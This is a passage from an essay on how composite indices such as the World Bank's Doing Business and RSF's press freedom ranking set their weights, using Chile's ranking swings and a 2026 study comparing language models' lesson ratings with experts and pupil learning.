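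Equal weights are easier to use, and builders can defend them as an open convention that they can't adjust to favour a particular country. But the builders still decide what to divide equally, as RSF did. Until its 2017 edition, Doing Business scored countries on three aspects of paying taxes, so the tax rate counted for a third of a tenth, or 3.3% of the total. The Bank then added a fourth aspect, covering refunds and corrections, and the tax rate's share fell to 2.5%.

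A third approach is to let people deliberate and then accept the weights they choose. This can give even those who lost the argument a reason to go along with the result. But deliberation doesn't make the weights true, and a second group could deliberate just as carefully and choose others. Who takes part also matters. The public consultation that the American drug panel suggested would have included people who use drugs as well as police.

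Andrea Saltelli, a statistician who worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, places composite indices somewhere between research and campaigning, as the title *Composite Indicators between Analysis and Advocacy* (Saltelli, 2007) suggests. *Advocacy, analysis and quality. The Bermuda triangle of Statistics* describes such indices as giving a voice to many different actors and views of what is good. On this view, RSF can legitimately use its index to put pressure on governments. But anyone who uses the index to grade an AI model also adopts the campaigner's judgement of what matters most, and should be able to defend it.

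### How Chile fell 23 places

People treated the single weighted total in Doing Business as a fact about a country. Newspapers put the ranking on their front pages and politicians cited it in election campaigns. According to Alfaro and colleagues, the World Bank used the index or its indicators in 681 lending projects worth $15.5 billion.

A country's rank could change a lot without much change in its laws. Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, reported in 2018 that Chile had fallen from 34th place in 2014 to 41st, 48th and then 57th, before recovering to 55th. The socialist Michelle Bachelet was president for most of that time. Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported that political motives might have affected the ranking. Romer soon withdrew that suggestion, but the Bank's changes in method did affect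 Chile's rank.

In a blog post, *Doing Business*, Romer used only the variables available for all five editions and found that Chile had fallen five places instead of 21. Romer warned that this was just one way to hold the method constant. In the final year, Chile rose in the published ranking but fell in Romer's.

The Bank then commissioned an audit. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, found no manipulation of Chile's data in the 2015 to 2017 editions and a sound economic reason for each major change in method. They also compared scores for the same year under the old and new methods. These are the changes in the 2015 edition.

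| Topic | Chile, old method | Chile, new method | Chile's change | Average change, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting credit | 68.8 | 50.0 | −18.8 | −11.9 |
| Protecting minority investors | 66.7 | 60.0 | −6.7 | −1.3 |
| Resolving insolvency | 31.5 | 47.0 | +15.5 | +4.2 |
| Overall score | 72.8 | 71.8 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

Chile's score for credit fell by almost 19 points although its credit laws did not change. The overall score barely changed, because each topic made up only a tenth of it and the gain on insolvency offset most of the losses. Over the three editions, changes in method lowered Chile's overall score by 2.7 points and the average country's by 2.3.

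A difference of 0.4 points could explain most of a fall of more than 20 places, because scores were bunched in the middle of this ranking, as in many others. The average for all countries doesn't show what happened to the countries ranked closest to Chile. If they gained from the new methods while countries far above or below them lost, Chile could drop many places even though its own loss was close to average.

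Sandefur and Wadhwa, two researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, argued in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* that such swings made the numbers unreliable, although they found smaller differences for most other countries. Shanta Devarajan, a senior director at the Bank, replied in *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018), published by the center. A new definition will naturally produce a new ranking, and Devarajan pointed out that the Bank had changed its methods after consulting academics, officials, its own staff and its board, and that it discouraged comparisons of ranks across those changes.

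Devarajan is right that builders may improve a definition. But his defence means giving up the idea that the total measures a fixed quantity called the ease of doing business. If Chile can be 34th under one careful definition and much lower under another, neither rank is simply the truth about Chile. The Bank also encouraged the comparisons over time that it warned against, by heavily publicising the "top reformers" each year. Devarajan's list of people consulted includes officials from the ranked countries but doesn't mention workers or business owners.

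Some of the Bank's choices were plainly value judgments. Doing Business gave countries more points for lower taxes on companies, but every country with a total rate at or below 26.1% of profits got full marks. Alfaro and colleagues call this limit an ad hoc compromise. Where it should go depends on how much public services matter compared with company profits. Sandefur and Wadhwa joke that a lawless state of nature would get the best score on almost every topic, but that was unfair by 2018, since the Bank had added points for things such as building safety and a reliable electricity supply.

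The more serious scandal came later, when staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The World Bank (2021) then paused the report, ordered a series of reviews and ended it in September 2021. Alfaro and colleagues describe an internal audit which found that staff had altered scores to make Saudi Arabia the top reformer and to push Azerbaijan out of the top ten. Morck and Shou had examined earlier editions, so the audit doesn't contradict their findings, but they had been too confident in the Bank's internal checks.

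Manipulated data show how attractive a target a single ranking can be, but not that the weights were wrong. Alfaro and colleagues recommended keeping and improving most of the indicators but dropping the total, whose weights they call arbitrary. One of the six reviewers, Justin Sandefur, was already a critic of the rankings, but in 2013 a different panel had also recommended dropping them.

B-READY, the Bank's replacement for Doing Business, covers ten topics in three groups. Asia Times reported that its pilot edition didn't rank countries by a single score. Bank managers had defended the Doing Business ranking by predicting that somebody else would produce one if they didn't. People still want an overall ranking. In The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report*, the head of the Philippine agency against red tape gives the country's overall place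 among 101 economies.

### When there is an outcome to check against

An index has firmer support if it predicts something that people can observe separately. Doing Business had some evidence of this kind. In a sample of 85 countries from 1999, for example, those with better scores for starting a business had less corruption and smaller informal economies. But Alfaro and colleagues note that most of the research compared different countries at one time, so it couldn't show that raising a country's score would improve anything. Only one of the studies the Bank cited tested whether changes in an indicator went with changes in the outcome. The studies also tested topics one at a time, so they didn't support the weights used to combine the topics.

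An outcome can help set the weights. If one teaching practice raises pupils' test scores by three points and another by one, an index meant to predict test scores should weight them three to one. Research can measure these effects, but people still have to decide which outcomes matter and how much. Suppose the second practice also raises pupils' enjoyment of school by two points, and the first doesn't affect it. If test scores and enjoyment count equally, the two practices deserve the same weight. If test scores count for three-quarters, the first deserves 1.8 times as much weight as the second.

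*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) is also about teaching, and it compares AI models with both experts and an outcome. The researchers gave 16 language models transcripts of mathematics lessons for American fourth and fifth graders. The models rated seven aspects of each lesson, such as how the teacher managed behaviour and dealt with pupils' mistakes. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video.

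Hardy and Kim measured the outcome with value-added scores, which estimate how much more a teacher's pupils learned in a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict. They then took pairs of lessons and checked whether the models ranked them in the same order as the experts did, and whether that order matched the value-added scores.

The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Models that matched the experts more closely were no better at identifying the lessons of teachers whose pupils learned more, and many were worse. For some tasks, the models tended to rank lessons higher when the teacher's pupils learned less.

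Combining models didn't solve the problem. Hardy and Kim tried two methods: giving more weight to models that did well on a test of teaching knowledge, and counting only ratings on which three models agreed. Both often made the match with learning worse. Models can agree because they share an error. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only about 15% of the variation in error. Hardy and Kim suggest that much of the rest comes from similar training data, which is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

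It may seem odd that a model can agree with experts, and experts with an outcome, while the model disagrees with the outcome. But correlations don't carry over in this way unless they are high. If the model's correlation with the experts is a and the experts' correlation with the outcome is b, the model's correlation with the outcome can be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

| Model with experts | Experts with outcome | Lowest possible, model with outcome | Highest possible, model with outcome |
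|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.39 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

Close agreement with experts can guarantee little about how well a model predicts the outcome. In an invented example, if the experts' ratings correlate with the outcome at only 0.2, the model would have to correlate with the experts at more than 0.98 before its correlation with the outcome was certain to be positive.

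The teaching study has weaknesses. A value-added score is a noisy estimate for a teacher's whole year, while each model read only part of one lesson. Such noise usually pulls correlations towards zero rather than below it, though chance can make them negative in a small sample. The models also read transcripts while the experts watched videos, which matters for judging something like behaviour. Some of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, were old by late 2026, so newer ones might do better.

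Test results also don't cover everything a good teacher does. An expert might rate a lesson highly because it made shy children willing to speak, and a model that agreed wouldn't be wrong just because test scores didn't rise. But if a school wants to use the ratings to find teachers who raise test scores, the study is good evidence that agreement with experts isn't enough.

Researchers have no comparable outcome for checking the press freedom index as a whole, but they can check some of its parts, such as whether a court has jailed a reporter.

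### The case for one public standard

The best argument for using a single index is that a published formula gives everyone the same standard, which they can check and argue with. This holds even if the index isn't the true answer. In the dispute over Chile, for example, Romer, Sandefur and Wadhwa could recalculate the rankings because the World Bank had published so much of the underlying data, and they posted their own calculations for others to check. Nobody could have done this if a committee of experts had just announced that Chile was 57th.

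A fixed standard also keeps people who test AI models from choosing the weights after seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer could pick the weights that made its own model look best. When researchers use the same edition of the same index, they can compare models fairly, at least on that index.

There is also a practical case for composite indices. Charles et al. (2022), in *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy*, argue that they help focus policy debates. Morck and Shou give the example of Rwanda, which cut delays in construction, electricity connections and customs to improve its standing in Doing Business. Pressure to rank higher is useful only when the index rewards the right things. Alfaro and colleagues report that other governments resisted sound advice from the World Bank's own experts because it conflicted with the index.

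These benefits depend on the standard staying the same. Morck and Shou suggested that the Bank publish a separate ranking based only on the parts of the index that hadn't changed, and add new indicators for new concerns instead of altering old ones. Researchers who test AI models can similarly name the edition they used and keep to it when they compare models.

A speed limit is useful for much the same reasons. Everyone can know it, the police can check it, and voters can ask for a different one. A driver who goes 55 where the limit is 50 has broken the limit but hasn't necessarily misjudged what speed is safe. Similarly, a public index can support the claim that one model's scores are closer than another's to RSF's 2024 scores. It can't show that the closer model understands press freedom better, because another defensible index might reverse their order.

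The argument is even weaker as a reason to train models to reproduce an index's totals. It justifies an index by its openness, since readers of RSF's ranking can look up the weights and object to them. But someone who asks a chatbot whether a country's press is free may get an answer that reflects RSF's trade-offs without learning that there were any.

This argument also assumes more openness than some indices have. Outsiders can dispute whether safety should make up a fifth of RSF's total, but they can't check the experts' answers behind a country's safety score.
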